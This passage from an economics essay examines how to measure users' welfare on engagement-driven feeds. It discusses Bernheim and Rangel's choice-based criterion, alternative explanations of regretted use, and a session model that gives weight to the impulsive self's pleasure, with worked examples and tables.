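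Lerman recommends following users' preferences over time, and says whose values a system should serve is a normative question. Still, neither Brown nor Lerman returns to revealed preference. Brown wants platforms to ask users what they want, and Lerman wants them to use surveys and other methods that prompt people to deliberate.

### Ranking options only where choices agree

Economists have also proposed a welfare standard that doesn't require choosing between the selves. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, say that x is unambiguously chosen over y if, roughly, a person never chooses y when x is available. If she chooses x under some conditions and y under others, neither ranks above the other. Under weak assumptions the ranking has no cycles, so there is always an option that no other option beats. It also ranks at least as many options as any other criterion that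 never overrules choice. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim defends the approach because it needs no unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives, which means it doesn't need to assume an inner rational agent.

In O'Donoghue and Rabin's example of putting off unpleasant work, a person with a β of 0.8 chooses between seven hours on 1 April and eight on 15 April. Her choice depends on when she makes it, so the criterion doesn't rank the two dates. If waiting meant nine hours of work, she would choose 1 April whether she decided in February or on the day, because nine hours two weeks away count as 7.2, and the criterion would rank the earlier date higher. It fails to rank the dates only when the later job takes between 7 and 8.75 hours. If β were 0.95, that range would end at about 7.4 hours. This fits Bernheim and Rangel's aim, since their framework approaches standard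 welfare economics as departures from rational choice become small.

On a feed, the criterion would reach some conclusions:

- While the user still wants more, both selves would go on, so another item ranks above leaving.
- If a platform offered a lesson both as one short video and as a series of five, and she always took the short one, the short one would rank higher despite its lower engagement.

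The criterion would not rank leaving against staying in the overrun. The user leaves if a break interrupts the feed and goes on if nothing does, so neither option is unambiguously better. The criterion also can't measure how bad a choice is. If a user plans to watch a good film but picks a tempting video on the night, it doesn't show whether the video harms her slightly or enormously.

The criterion can also favour the tempting item. In the earlier example, item A scored higher than item B on both clicks and ratings, although B was worth twice as much to the user. If she used the click weights when choosing in the evening and the rating weights when planning ahead, she would pick A both times, so the criterion would rank A above B. It would stop doing so only if she sometimes gave enrichment a weight above 0.8.

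Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that their criterion leaves some options unranked, and say that it can be refined in principled ways. One refinement would be to ignore choices that people make just after a gripping item. This would again make the reflective self's judgement the measure of welfare. It would rest on the claim that some choices are less trustworthy than others, which someone would have to justify.

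### Other explanations of regret

In the models, regretted use comes from a loss of control, but people could regret a session for other reasons, such as overestimating how much they would enjoy it. Suppose p is 0, q is 0.5 and W is 1, and a user expects items to be worth 3 when they are worth 0.8. She expects to gain 4 from a visit but loses 0.4, although her impulsive self never takes over. Kleinberg and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that users correctly estimate what a visit is worth.

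Alternatively, her mood may change, so that she values light videos in the evening and judges them more strictly the next morning, without being wrong either time. Or she may feel guilty about time she enjoyed and would spend the same way again.

The predictions in the table are deductions from these accounts, not experimental findings.

| Source of regret | What she does at a break | Whether she wants a time limit | When she reports regret |
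|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive self keeps her there | Often leaves, especially late in the session | Yes, if she foresees the overrun | As soon as she stops, mostly after long sessions |
| Wrong prediction of enjoyment | Stays, because the next item still looks worthwhile | No, accurate information would be enough | After short sessions too, but less as she learns |
| Change of mood | Stays | Yes in the morning, no in the evening | The next day, but not during the session |
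| Guilt | Stays, unless the break makes her feel guilty | Perhaps, to live up to an ideal | When someone asks, depending on the wording |

The evidence from Allcott and colleagues suggests that wrong predictions are not the whole explanation. Participants kept their limits for twelve weeks, whereas people who had merely overestimated their enjoyment could have learned to use the apps less without a limit. But a change of mood explains the limits about as well as a loss of control does. The difference matters for welfare because only the user whose mood changed got what she wanted at the time.

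### Giving the impulsive self some weight

The session model can include the impulsive self's pleasure with one more term. Suppose each item that appeals to that self gives the user momentary pleasure worth h, of which a share ω counts towards her welfare, and write c for ωh. On average, p × E[T] of the items in a session appeal to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues don't consider this version, but adding c for each of those items to their formula gives

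welfare = v̄/(1 − q) − (W − cp) × E[T].

The pleasure makes up for part of what she loses by not spending the time elsewhere. If c is 0, this is the original formula. If what she would do elsewhere also pleases the impulsive self, W rises and cancels some of this effect. Her reflective self still decides whether to visit, so her behaviour doesn't change.

The table uses the earlier example in which only moreishness varies, with v̄ = 3, q = 0.5 and W = 1. Engagement peaks at p = 0.8.

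| Moreishness p | Welfare if c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.75 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.8 |

If c is positive, the most engaging feed is no longer worthless to her. Up to c = 0.5, the best feed still has no moreishness. Above that, some moreishness is good for her, and the best p rises with c until it reaches 0.8 at about c = 0.96. In this example, a platform that maximizes engagement therefore also maximizes her welfare once the pleasure of an appealing item counts for nearly as much as the time it takes.

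Other conclusions are less sensitive to c. Welfare is 1 + 3.75c on the chips feed and 7 + 2.5c on the salad feed, so the chips feed gives higher welfare only if c is above 4.8, which is more than the 3 that a wanted item is worth to the reflective self. A lesson spread over five videos is as wasteful as before, because no impulse is involved. Session lengths still can't be used to tell which feed is which, or to infer c.

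A high p does not imply a high c either, because anger, like delight, can keep a user scrolling. In the Twitter experiment by Milli, Carroll and colleagues, the algorithm's selection raised readers' anger by more than twice as much as their happiness. If such items filled the overrun, c could be negative, and a standard that counted only the reflective self's judgement would understate the harm.
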